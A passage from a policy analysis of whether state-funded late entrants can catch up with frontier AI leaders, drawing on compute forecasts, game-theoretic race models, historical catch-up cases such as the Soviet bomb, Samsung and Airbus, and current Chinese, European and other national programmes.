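Slower growth in training compute makes the lag longer but much easier to close, because the leader adds less compute while the late entrant is building. Such a slowdown is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. Training compute has grown faster partly because leading laboratories have obtained a larger share of the world's chips, and that share can't rise forever.

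Developers have also lengthened their training runs by about 1.4 times a year. Epoch AI expects further lengthening to stop being worthwhile once runs last about nine months, which frontier runs could reach around 2027. Without longer runs, fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6-fold. To make up the difference, companies would have to buy chips faster, and Epoch AI argues that speeding up chip production much further would require dramatic economic changes. The four technology companies also have less cash to spare, with $62 billion left over in the past 12 months after paying for their investments, 70% less than in the 12 months before.

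China's measured lag of roughly three to eight months is much shorter than 17 months. Better software explains much of the difference. If new methods made training three times as efficient each year, effective compute at the frontier would grow 15-fold a year. A tenfold shortage of compute would then put Chinese laboratories about ten months behind, provided they learned the methods as soon as American ones did. If the methods made training ten times as efficient each year, the lag would be about seven months.

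China's shortage may also be less than tenfold. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11%. That makes the gap roughly sixfold. The 11% measures electrical power, so it probably overstates China's share because Chinese chips are less efficient, but it also excludes smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. A sixfold shortage and a threefold yearly software gain would produce a lag of about eight months, close to CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

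This rough agreement suggests that a late entrant with far less compute can stay within a year of the leader only while it keeps learning the leader's methods quickly. If those methods stopped leaking, the state would have to buy much more compute to keep the lag from growing. The agreement doesn't establish that compute causes the whole lag, because distillation shortens the lag, slow copying lengthens it, and a country's total stock of chips doesn't show how many its best laboratory can use for training.

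### Why it matters when the spending starts

Sytsma tested how well a follower could stop a gap from widening once it was already large. He took the simulated contests that ended with the leader a hundred times richer than the follower and reran them from the point when the leader was five times richer, with measures against the leader in place.

His denial measures restrict the leader's access to chips and infrastructure. In the model, they slow its research and reduce both what it learns from deployment and how much of its income it turns into hardware. His containment measures use standards and procurement rules to restrict the leader's sales in other countries. The table gives the share of cases in which each kept the income gap below a hundredfold until year 20.

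| Measures | Self-accelerating research | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

These figures don't show whether a late entrant can catch up by spending, because every policy they cover hinders the leader and none gives the follower a public laboratory or data centre. Few countries with a fifth of the leader's income could impose such restrictions unless they controlled something the leader needed. A case also counts as a success if the gap ends at 90-fold, which would still leave the follower far behind.

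The measures do poorly against self-accelerating research partly because they are mild. Strong denial lowers λ_x, the rate at which a technology lead compounds, by 0.06 a year, while the simulations allow rates of up to 0.5. Most of the leads therefore keep compounding. The 93% figure is also uncertain, because it comes from only about 80 simulations.

Starting earlier helps. When research is self-accelerating, strong denial succeeds in about a quarter of cases if it begins while the gap is still small. In the other cases, strong denial works about equally well at any of the earlier starting points, but weaker measures lose much of their effect if delayed.

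A simplified version of Sytsma's technology equation can show when early spending would have the same advantage. Suppose the log gap *g* grows at a rate λ, and public spending closes a fixed amount σ of it each year:

d*g*/d*t* = λ·*g* − σ

The gap shrinks only if σ is larger than λ·*g*. If λ is 0.25 a year, spending has to close at least 0.10 a year when the leader is 1.5 times ahead, and 0.40 when the leader is five times ahead. Without any spending, the lead would take about five and a half years to grow from 1.5 times to five times. If the income gap widened in the same way, the late entrant would then need four times the effect from an economy less than a third of its earlier size relative to the leader's.

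If λ is negative, the gap closes by itself and spending only speeds this up. Waiting then costs much less, and may even save money because chips get cheaper. The case for hurrying therefore depends on whether a lead in AI tends to grow by itself, which nobody has yet established. Sytsma warns that a government that waits for certainty may be too late to respond effectively.

A government can limit the cost of guessing wrong by paying early for what takes longest and keeps its value. Grid connections, power stations and trained engineers would be useful even if the AI race died down. It can order chips later, when it has somewhere to put them and a better idea of how fast the frontier is moving.

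### When does it make sense to race?

A state may be able to pay for a race that isn't worth entering. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two equally capable countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. The winner gets *A*, and the loser gets *B* because it can still use the technology later. If only one country accelerates, the careful one wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If at least one accelerates, both face an expected harm *c* from accidents, misuse or conflict.

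Accelerating against a careful rival pays if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose winning is worth 60 points more than losing, and a careful country has a 30% chance of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating then gains a country 12 points. If the danger subtracts 5 points, both countries will race, even though both would do better by holding back. If it subtracts 20, neither wants to race as long as it trusts the other to be careful.

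Once a rival is already racing, joining is always the better choice in Abraham and colleagues' model, because they assume that one racing country creates the full danger and a second adds nothing to it. The case this makes for late entrants to race is limited, because the model leaves out the cost of racing and gives both countries equal chances when they make the same choice.

Including the cost of the spending changes the result considerably. Suppose a late entrant spends 3% of GDP a year for ten years, and this raises its chance of winning from 5% to 15%. Ignoring interest, it spends 30% of a year's output to gain ten percentage points, so the spending is worthwhile only if winning is worth at least three years' output more than losing. If the same spending raises its chance only from 1% to 2%, winning has to be worth at least 30 years' output more. A country far behind may therefore reasonably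 stay out even if it thinks winning would be enormously valuable.

Abraham and colleagues also examine a race with many rounds, in which countries earn something from ordinary AI before AGI arrives. With the 5-point danger, racing against a careful rival nets a country 7 points when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds as long as careful development earns at least 0.8 points more per round than racing alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 7 points more, so restraint is easier while AGI seems far away. The researchers acknowledge that following might turn out to be better than leading, which would change the reasons to race.

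*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two unequal countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. It gives racing a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers, and allows the harm from losing control to exceed the value of winning.

A race is hardest to avoid when the frontrunner and the laggard are nearly level, because a small increase in speed could decide who wins. When the frontrunner is further ahead, it may prefer to pause and make its systems safe. The laggard may then race, because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. If both fear catastrophe enough, they both pause. A pause is also easier to sustain when the prize for winning is smaller or there is more doubt about whether superintelligence is possible.

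A government that spends enough to draw nearly level could therefore make the race more dangerous. In this model, racing means accepting less safety rather than buying more chips, so a late entrant could invest heavily and still be careful. But the leader might doubt that the entrant was being careful, because a new data centre looks much the same whatever its owner intends. Two of the model's creators are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. Their result depends on how bad governments think a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race, which can't be determined from the model.

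### Cheaper aims

A country could choose to stay a year behind. If the cost of a frontier training run grows 3.5-fold a year, last year's run cost about 29% as much as this year's. With cheaper chips and a threefold gain in software efficiency, repeating last year's run now would cost about 7% as much as this year's frontier run. The country would avoid most of the expense of being first, though it would still have to pay for researchers and experiments.

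The saving is large because the late entrant's model would be much less capable than the leader's. On the same assumptions, the leader would have 15 times as much effective compute. A model a year old may be good enough for schools, hospitals and most offices, and it would keep them running if a foreign supplier cut them off. It would be much less useful against an attacker with the newest hacking model. If progress sped up, a year's delay would be a far greater handicap.

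Leading in adoption costs even less, and export controls don't prevent it unless the country needs its own scarce chips. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that a country can adopt AI quickly even if it is behind in research, and attributes high use in the Emirates and Singapore partly to their investment in fast internet and digital skills. It also cites a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 companies in late 2025, in which only 7% used AI significantly and the most commonly named barrier was a lack of skills. Public money can pay for training, but it can't make reluctant managers reorganise their companies.

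The economic value of adopting AI is very uncertain. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. In late 2025 Anthropic estimated that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points to American labour productivity growth every year for a decade. Applied to the European Union's economy, Acemoglu's figure would be worth about $145 billion a year by the tenth year, and Anthropic's more than $4 trillion. Acemoglu was writing about much weaker AI, while Anthropic has an interest in a high figure. If Anthropic's estimate is even roughly right, failing to adopt AI would cost Europe far more than failing to build the best model.

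Adopters still depend on their suppliers, however. A country that relies on one foreign laboratory can lose access, face higher prices or be denied the supplier's best model. It can reduce these risks by using several suppliers and keeping an open-weight model, even a weaker one, ready on its own machines.

A late entrant can also seek power over something the leader needs. The Netherlands has this through ASML and Taiwan through TSMC, while China dominates the supply of critical minerals used in Nvidia's chips. Sytsma's denial measures assume that a country has the power to hinder a leader, and such a position gives it some of that power. The country could also trade reliable supplies for guaranteed access to the best models.

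Few countries can quickly buy control of a supply-chain chokepoint. ASML spent about two decades developing its most advanced chipmaking machines, with suppliers and research partners in several countries. Protecting an existing chokepoint is much cheaper than creating one, but using it encourages customers to find alternatives, as China did when it turned to Huawei, and may provoke retaliation. The Dutch government could stop ASML's exports, but ASML depends on American components and technology, so the US government could make it very hard for the company to keep building machines.

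## What earlier technologies show about leaders and state-funded latecomers

The idea that the first entrant keeps its lead owes a lot to studies of companies, many of which were seriously flawed. In the 1980s, researchers using large business databases found that pioneers held about 30% of their markets, roughly twice the share of late entrants. But the databases covered only companies that were still in business, and let those companies report whether they had been pioneers. In one database, 52% of companies said they had been.

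### How often pioneers fail

Golder and Tellis's *Pioneer Advantage* (1993) avoided this survivorship bias by using magazines and books published when each market was new. They identified the first company to sell a product in each of 36 categories, from cameras to video games, and found that 47% of these pioneers had failed. The pioneers' average market share was 10%, or 19% among survivors. Leaving out the failures therefore explains about half of the gap between 10% and the earlier figure of 30%.

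Much of the rest probably comes from mistaking later entrants for pioneers. Chux disposable nappies were on sale 11 years before Pampers, and a company called MITS sold personal computers before Apple did, but many people think Pampers and Apple came first. Only four of the 36 true pioneers still led their markets.

The companies that led while a market was first growing quickly did much better. Only 8% of them had failed and more than half still led, although on average they had entered 13 years after the pioneer. Golder and Tellis attribute this to the companies' willingness to commit large resources. This gives limited support to the idea that a rich government could start late and catch up, because the companies were selected for having already succeeded, which makes their good later record less surprising. The comparison leaves out late entrants that spent heavily and failed.

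In one study, 67% of pioneers in durable goods failed, compared with 28% of pioneers in products like soap and soft drinks, probably because the technology of durable goods changed faster. That is a bad sign for pioneers in AI. But the study measured market share rather than profit, so some pioneers may have made good money before they failed.

Later work focused on when being first is an advantage. *Pioneer advantage* (Cahill, 1996) argues that a pioneer keeps its advantage only by continually improving its product, while imitators can wait until the market starts to grow. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) adds that a late entrant can overtake the pioneer by innovating, as Gillette overtook Star in safety razors. Similarly, in AI, OpenAI opened the mass market for chatbots in 2022, and by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic reported higher revenue, although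 the two companies count their sales differently.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The best-known case of state-funded catch-up is the Soviet atomic bomb, first tested in August 1949, four years after the first American test in July 1945. Stalin had approved a research project in 1942, but in early 1945 it still employed no more than about a thousand people. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he made it the country's highest priority.

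By 1951 the Soviet atomic project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it, according to the historian David Holloway in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Labour is a better measure of the cost than roubles, because the state set the prices and used prisoners for some of the mining and building. The Soviet Union did this soon after losing 26 or 27 million people in the war.

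Espionage greatly helped the Soviet atomic bomb project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb followed that design. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, wrote in a letter quoted by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) that espionage had let his team "bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the work. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate that Fuchs saved the project between six months and two years. In 1950 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated the saving at one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*.

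Without the spies, the Soviet Union would probably still have had a bomb by about 1951. It had a strong community of physicists, who in 1941 had estimated for themselves how much uranium a bomb would need. They also had to check everything Fuchs sent, in case it was wrong, and they knew from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible.

The hydrogen bomb shows how the Soviet project fared with far less help from spies. Fuchs's information on it was misleading, and Holloway found no evidence of later leaks, according to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books. The Soviet Union still tested a modern two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the United States. That lag was a year shorter than the one for the atomic bomb.

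The United States also tried to deny the Soviet Union the uranium it needed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. The Soviet Union didn't yet know where it would get its own. It seized 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany, which Kurchatov thought saved a year on the first experimental reactor, and then found large deposits in its occupation zone. Uranium turned out to be common enough that a determined search could find it. Advanced chipmaking machines are much harder to replace because they have to be built rather than mined.

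The United States got surprisingly little from its four-year nuclear monopoly. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped to use the bomb to pressure Moscow, but Stalin expected this and took care to look unafraid. He blockaded West Berlin in 1948, while only the United States had the bomb. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control, failed partly because Stalin suspected it would make the monopoly permanent. Western writers discussed attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, but no government adopted the idea.

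The United States had military as well as moral reasons for restraint. In 1948 it had only about 50 bombs. Holloway describes a later Russian study which concluded that even the thousand or so it had in 1953 wouldn't have won a war against the Soviet Union, but that its roughly 5,000 weapons of 1957, many of them hydrogen bombs, could have turned the country into a radioactive desert. The American monopoly had ended long before then. The United States kept its lead in numbers much longer than its lead in technology, since in the mid-1950s the Soviet stockpile was still only about a tenth as large. Similarly, a country that matches the leader's first AI model could remain far behind in how many copies it can run.

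### Soviet computers

The Soviet Union did much worse in computing, even though it again had spies, good scientists and a willingness to spend. In the late 1960s it decided to base its main family of computers, Ryad, on IBM's System/360. According to the CIA, planners chose the design because IBM had mass-produced it successfully and they hoped to run IBM's programs. They expected copying to save time and money, but the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* describes an effort at least three years behind schedule and far from large-scale production. IBM announced the System/360's successor in 1970, before the first Ryad machines were ready.

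The Soviet bloc eventually built more than 15,000 of these computers. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers*, a 1978 survey, describes the family as effectively reverse-engineered from IBM's and backward by Western and Japanese standards, but still important to the bloc's economy. The programme therefore supplied usable machines without closing the gap.

| Estimate | Soviet lag |
|---|---|
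| CIA, general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s | About 7 years |
| Time magazine, citing Western experts | 3 to 10 years, and not closing |
| CIA, 1985 | 3 years for internal memory, over 10 for the best magnetic storage |
| CIA, citing Western experts in the 1980s | 5 to 10 years or more for information technology |

The CIA expected the lag to lengthen because the Soviet bloc had copied IBM's architecture. Its future machines had to stay compatible with that architecture, so engineers had to wait to see what IBM did next. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) also forecast that the American lead would grow slightly for the rest of the decade. These are an adversary's estimates of different products and don't establish a precise trend, but none suggests that the Soviet Union was catching up. If computer performance doubled every two years, a seven-year lag would have left Soviet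 machines with about an eleventh of the performance of Western ones.

Export restrictions were part of the reason. The United States and its allies had long banned sales of advanced computers to the Soviet Union, and Time reported that Washington had blocked the sale of a $13 million machine. But the bloc's difficulties went well beyond missing hardware. The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* notes that it did better with major hardware than with software. Unlike a bomb project, which needs a small number of devices that work once, a computer industry has to produce thousands of reliable machines, along with printers, disk drives, programs and repairs. A Soviet factory manager who disliked the result couldn't buy from another supplier.

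### Japan's chip consortium and its Fifth Generation

Japan succeeded with one computing project and failed with the next, although the same ministry ran both and many of the same companies took part. In 1976 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) brought Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba together in a four-year research association. They feared that IBM was about to build computers from far denser chips than anyone in Japan could make. The association spent about ¥70 billion, then around $300 million. The state lent roughly 40% of this, which the companies would repay out of any profits.

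About 100 researchers worked in a shared laboratory on problems all five companies faced, such as how to print finer patterns on silicon. The companies designed their own chips separately and competed fiercely to sell them. By the early 1980s they had most of the world market for the newest memory chips. In 1985 Intel gave up making memory, and the following year Japan overtook the United States in total chip sales.

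The consortium was only partly responsible for Japan's success in memory chips. Japanese companies were already selling large numbers of them before its results reached their factories, and they invested far more of their own money than the state lent them. The consortium may have most helped the makers of chipmaking equipment, who gave Japan a domestic supply of machines it had previously imported.

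In 1982 Japan's trade ministry, MITI, started the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to leap past the United States with a new type of computer for AI. The machines would run many processors in parallel and reason by applying rules of logic. Over ten years the state spent about ¥54 billion (around $400 million), paying for nearly everything because companies were reluctant to contribute. Researchers built working prototypes, but ordinary commercial computers improved so quickly that hardly anybody wanted specialised ones. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

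The chip consortium had pursued something its members knew they could sell, along a path the whole industry was following, whereas the Fifth Generation was a ten-year bet on a theory of AI that turned out to be wrong. The comparison is a little unfair, since projects that try to leap ahead should fail more often than projects that try to catch up. But a government that tried to overtake today's AI leaders by backing an entirely new approach would be taking the same kind of risk as the Fifth Generation, and it would need a way to find out early if it had chosen badly.

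### Korean memory chips and Airbus

South Korea then overtook Japan in memory chips, as Japan had overtaken the United States. When Samsung decided in 1983 to make advanced memory chips, it was about four years behind. It licensed a chip design from the American company Micron, got help with production from Sharp in Japan, and hired Korean engineers who had worked in the United States. It could also buy the machines it needed from the same suppliers as its rivals.

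Samsung lost money on memory chips for several years. It kept going with profits from its other businesses and cheap credit, which the government had long steered towards favoured industries. From 1986 the state also paid more than half the cost of a joint research project, worth about $110 million, on a later generation of memory chips. A trade agreement between the US and Japan that year raised the price of Japanese chips, and a boom in 1988 let Samsung recover its losses. By 1992 it was the largest maker of the main type of memory chip and had become one of the first companies to develop the next generation.

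Airbus took longer to catch up, and didn't deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. France and Germany founded it in 1970 to end American dominance of large airliners, and other European governments joined later. The governments lent Airbus money to develop each new aircraft, which it had to repay only if the aircraft sold. The United States estimates this subsidised financing at $18 billion. Airlines keep the same model for decades, so Airbus could still sell an aircraft that was ten years late. It could also buy engines from American companies.

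### Gerschenkron's argument

Gerschenkron's "advantage of backwardness" helps explain why the state appears in all these cases. He noticed that the later a country in 19th-century Europe industrialised, the faster its industry tended to grow once it started. The further a country's technology lagged behind what it could adopt, the more it stood to gain from industrialising. But modern factories were much bigger and more expensive than the workshops Britain had started with, so a poor country couldn't finance them from the savings of individual factory owners.

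The capital had to come from elsewhere, and in Germany it came from large banks. Russia was further behind and had too little trust in business for banks to do the same, so in the 1890s the state raised the money through taxes and spent it on railways and heavy industry. On this view, the further behind a country is, the more its government has to do. AI fits this view well because frontier laboratories now need sums that few investors outside the United States will provide.

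Gerschenkron drew mainly on countries that did industrialise, so his argument has a survivorship bias. Many poor countries were just as backward and got no advantage from it. In 1986 the economist Moses Abramovitz argued that a latecomer also needs "social capability", meaning education, competent organisations and other things that let it use foreign technology. The Soviet Union had enough of this in physics, but apparently not in computer manufacturing.

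### What the statistics say about industrial policy

Single cases can't reveal what would have happened without the state. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, review a newer generation of studies that try to find out. Earlier economists had often noticed that the industries with the most government support performed worst, and concluded that the support was useless or harmful. Juhász and colleagues explain why this doesn't follow, using the equation

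*g* = (1 − *θ*(1 − *s*))·*A* − *φ*·*α*(*s*)

Here *A* is the growth an industry could achieve, *θ* is the share of that growth that market failures prevent, and *s* is the share of the loss that a subsidy removes. The last term is the subsidy's cost, which depends on how capable the government is.

Suppose two industries could each grow by 10% a year, but market failures reduce that growth by a fifth in the first and three-fifths in the second. If a subsidy that removes a share *s* of the loss also lowers growth by 10*s*² percentage points, a government maximizing growth will set *s* at 0.1 for the first industry and 0.3 for the second. Growth then rises from 8% to 8.1% in the first and from 4% to 4.9% in the second. The second industry gets the larger subsidy and benefits more from it, but still grows more slowly. A corrupt government that gave money to its friends could produce the same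 pattern.

Newer studies examine cases where support arrived for reasons unrelated to an industry's prospects. During the Napoleonic Wars, for example, a blockade kept British goods out of some French regions more than others. The better-protected regions built more mechanised cotton mills, and the industry stayed there after the blockade ended. Export controls may be giving Chinese chipmakers similar protection from Nvidia, but they also restrict access to advanced chipmaking equipment, whereas the French spinners could still get modern machinery.

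In the 1970s, South Korea's military government deliberately promoted steel, chemicals and other heavy industries because it worried about national security. Even the World Bank wouldn't fund the projects at the time. The favoured industries increased their output and productivity, and their customers benefited. Juhász and colleagues think this programme was almost certainly exceptional. A study of steel policies in many countries found that in developing countries, the industries that bought the steel exported less. North American shipbuilders also had protection in the 19th century, and they switched from wood to metal but never became competitive abroad.

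Research programmes on the scale of the Apollo missions are closer to what a late entrant in AI would need. NASA received about 0.7% of American GDP in the mid-1960s, and manufacturing grew where it spent the money. American government research during the Second World War also shaped where inventions came from for decades, but all of that long-run effect came from the 5% of places that had been most inventive in 1930. Public money seems to have strengthened existing centres much more reliably than it created new ones, which is better news for China than for most countries without a leading laboratory. Soviet science towns, some of them built from nothing, are a partial exception because they also had lasting effects.

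The results also depend on how a state supports its industries. Chinese subsidies and tax holidays raised productivity more in industries with strong competition. In shipbuilding, subsidising production and investment worked relatively well for China, but paying new companies to enter wasted money. China also required foreign carmakers to form joint ventures with Chinese ones, which improved the quality of the Chinese partners' own models by 4% to 13%, largely because workers moved between the companies.

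These methods are good at detecting whether a policy changed an industry, but much worse at establishing whether the country as a whole benefited or whether a government left to itself would choose the right industries. Studies based on accidental protection avoid the problem of political favouritism, which real governments can't do. Juhász and Lane wrote some of the main studies they review, but they are candid about the limits and don't claim that what worked in Korea would work elsewhere.

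Governments also spend less on industrial policy than AI would require. The heaviest users outside China spend roughly 0.3% to 0.7% of GDP on all of it combined. The same share of the European Union's GDP would be roughly enough for one frontier laboratory, but nowhere near enough to match the American build-out.

### What separated success from failure

| Case | Target | Foreign knowledge and machines | Check on results | Outcome |
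|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | Fixed | Stolen designs, home-built plants | A test explosion | Level in four years |
| Soviet computers | Moving | Copied designs, restricted machines | Weak, because customers had no choice | Still years behind |
| Japanese chips | Moving along a known path | Both available | Export sales | Overtook the leader |
| Fifth Generation | Unknown | Mostly its own research | Little until the end | No market |
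| Samsung memory chips | Moving along a known path | Both available | Export sales | Overtook the leader in nine years |
| Airbus | Moving slowly | Both available | Orders from airlines | Overtook the leader in 33 years |

Samsung and Airbus needed long-term support, but the Soviet computer industry and the Fifth Generation project had it too and still failed. The successful projects had a reliable way to learn whether their work was good enough, without which long-term support can simply prolong a failure. The Soviet bomb project could test whether its device exploded, and Samsung and Airbus could see whether foreign customers bought their products.

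Six famous cases are too few to prove any of this, and they suffer from the same bias that Golder and Tellis found in studies of companies. Historians write about projects that changed something or failed spectacularly, and write little about the dozens of national computer and aircraft programmes that came to nothing.

In AI, a government that wants a particular capability has a fixed target, while one that wants to match the frontier has a moving target. Samsung's success suggests that a latecomer can catch up with a moving target. The capacity of memory chips grew about fourfold every three years, so a four-year lag put Samsung behind by a factor of about six. If effective compute in AI grows tenfold a year, a lag of less than ten months puts a late entrant behind by the same factor. By this rough measure, which compares two very different quantities, China is no further behind in AI than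 Samsung was in memory.

But Samsung had nine years to catch up, enough for memory chip capacity to double six times. At its recent pace, AI goes through six doublings in about 22 months, and a late entrant can't build factories or train engineers five times as fast to match. AI's path is also less predictable than that of memory chips, where everybody knew what the next generation would be. Reasoning models surprised most laboratories, though rivals copied them within months.

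For now, foreign knowledge about AI is fairly easy to get. Access to machines is the condition most in dispute. Japan, Korea and Airbus could buy what they couldn't make, while China has to replace restricted equipment through its own chip programme. Europe and the Emirates can buy chips as long as Washington allows it, so their position is closer to Samsung's than to the Soviet Union's.

Any government could make its support for a national AI laboratory depend on winning paying customers who are free to choose a foreign model. This would be a more reliable check on results than benchmark scores, which developers can raise by tuning their models to the tests. A laboratory that sells only to ministries would have less reason to notice that it was falling behind. Even if the laboratory won such customers, the country would still face the slower job of adopting the technology, which Ding considers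 decisive.

### Could a technology that improves itself break the pattern?

Critics of such comparisons object that none of these technologies could do research. Neither a bomb nor an airliner can design its successor. If AI can, the leader may pull away in a way that has no historical precedent.

Older technologies also helped to improve themselves to some extent. Manufacturers use machine tools to make better machine tools, and engineers have long used computers to design the next computers. Japan and Korea still caught up because they could buy the same tools as the leader, while the Soviet Union couldn't and stayed behind. This suggests that a late entrant's prospects will depend heavily on whether its researchers can use the leader's best models, as Chinese laboratories often do today. If American companies kept their strongest research models to themselves, the Soviet experience would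 be the more relevant precedent.

But in all the earlier cases, people did the thinking and their tools only made them faster. Soviet and American physicists were roughly equal in number and talent, regardless of what computers they had. A laboratory with millions of AI researchers would have a much larger advantage. If research gets harder faster than AI can speed it up, progress will slow again and the earlier cases will remain a reasonable guide. Otherwise, they are little help in estimating how large the gap could become.

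The earlier cases are more useful for estimating how long catching up takes. None of the successful programmes took less than about four years, including the Soviet atomic bomb project, where Stalin gave Kurchatov everything he asked for. If automated research packed three years of progress into each year, the frontier would advance by 12 years' worth of progress during a four-year programme. A late entrant would therefore need most of its chips, power and researchers in place before the acceleration started.

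## State programmes now trying to catch up

Governments usually announce far more money for AI than they have committed in approved budgets or signed contracts. An announcement may include private investment that nobody has promised yet. As of the end of 2026, China has been spending heavily on its chip industry for over a decade, while the European Union has not yet chosen who will build its largest AI programme.

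| Programme | Aim | Main obstacle | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Independence in chips, the frontier in models | Memory chips and chipmaking machines | About $100bn raised for the main chip fund since 2014 |
| European Union | Independence from foreign suppliers | Slow funding decisions, too few customers | €30bn announced, €1bn of EU money committed, no sites chosen |
| South Korea | 95% of the leading models' performance | Small home market, few researchers | AI budget of about 10tn won ($7bn) for 2026 |
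| United Arab Emirates | Secure access to the leader's technology | American export licences | Five-gigawatt campus announced, first 200 megawatts due in 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Independence in selected fields | Small budget, costly electricity | Up to £2bn promised by 2030, a £225m computer running |

### China: state money for chips, private money for models

China's main tool is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. Since 2014 it has raised about 139, 204 and 344 billion yuan in three rounds, or about $101 billion in all at the 2026 exchange rate. Shareholders pay in this capital over several years, and there is no public total for what the fund has spent from the third round.

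The Big Fund mostly buys shares in chip companies, and some of its deals add no new money. In June 2026 it became the third-largest shareholder in SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, as Cao (2026) reported in *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*. It did this by exchanging its stake in a SMIC subsidiary for shares in the parent company.

Smaller funds mix public and private money. The memory maker CXMT led a group that formed a 3.91 billion yuan fund that month, according to Cao's *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund* (2026). CXMT holds 30%, a fund linked to Shanghai's government 20% and an Alibaba affiliate 10.2%, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Çinli şirketler, çip sektöründe uzun vadeli yatırım için özel sermaye fonu kurdu*. In July the state insurer China Life was preparing a $737 million chip fund, Feng (2026) reported in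 *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*. These funds can support research that takes too long for ordinary venture capital, but they are small for this industry, where one advanced factory can cost more than $10 billion.

Beijing now wants to replace the whole supply chain. Its plan for electronics manufacturing up to 2030 gives top priority to "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits", according to *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (People's Daily Online, 2026).

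Chinese local governments subsidise the use of AI hardware as well as its production. In 2025 Shanghai offered 600 million yuan in vouchers for renting computing power. Several provinces cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres with Chinese chips, which use more power than Nvidia's for the same work.

China's central government launched the AI Plus programme in August 2025 to spread the use of AI. The programme aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It has no single budget because ministries, cities and state companies each pay for their own part. It depends less on the newest chips than a frontier laboratory does.

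Private capital paid for most of the progress at China's best-known laboratories. DeepSeek developed V3 and R1 with money from High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund. Moonshot's main early backers were Alibaba, Tencent and venture capital firms. Alibaba pays for its own models. In February 2025 it promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than the Big Fund's entire third round.

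Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, has had more direct help. In March 2025 investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put in about 1.8 billion yuan. Zhipu lost about 3 billion yuan in 2024, so at that rate the money would have covered roughly seven months of losses. It also had private backers and raised more money on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

Nobody has published a breakdown of the state's exact share. Public universities trained many of the researchers, and cheap electricity helps every laboratory, but the chip programme has so far contributed little to the best models. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips. Epoch AI reports that it couldn't complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia's.

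### How many chips China makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is much larger. Measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, Huawei will produce about 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's total will be just under 4% of Nvidia's.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations gave a similar figure in *China's AI Chip Deficit* in December 2025. In his most generous scenario, Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, and he projected that its output would be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In his middle scenario, Huawei makes half as many chips, and the share is under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

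Huawei has made more chips than many outsiders expected. In his generous scenario for 2025, McGuire assumed it would make 800,000, twice the highest public estimate he had found, and Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. But much of that output depended on foreign parts. Its leading chip that year contained processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled or obtained in breach of export controls.

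Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's AI chip output, which would put the country's total at around 1.1 million H100 equivalents, or nearly 5% of Nvidia's output. The American total is also higher than Nvidia's, since Google and others design their own chips.

The tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that feed it data. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before an American ban took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Half of Huawei's chips this year use slower, more ordinary memory instead. The table shows how much Huawei's output depends on where its memory comes from.

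| Year and source of memory | Huawei's output in H100 equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 880,000 | 3.8% |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | About 120,000 | 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM | About 11 million | 11% |
| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

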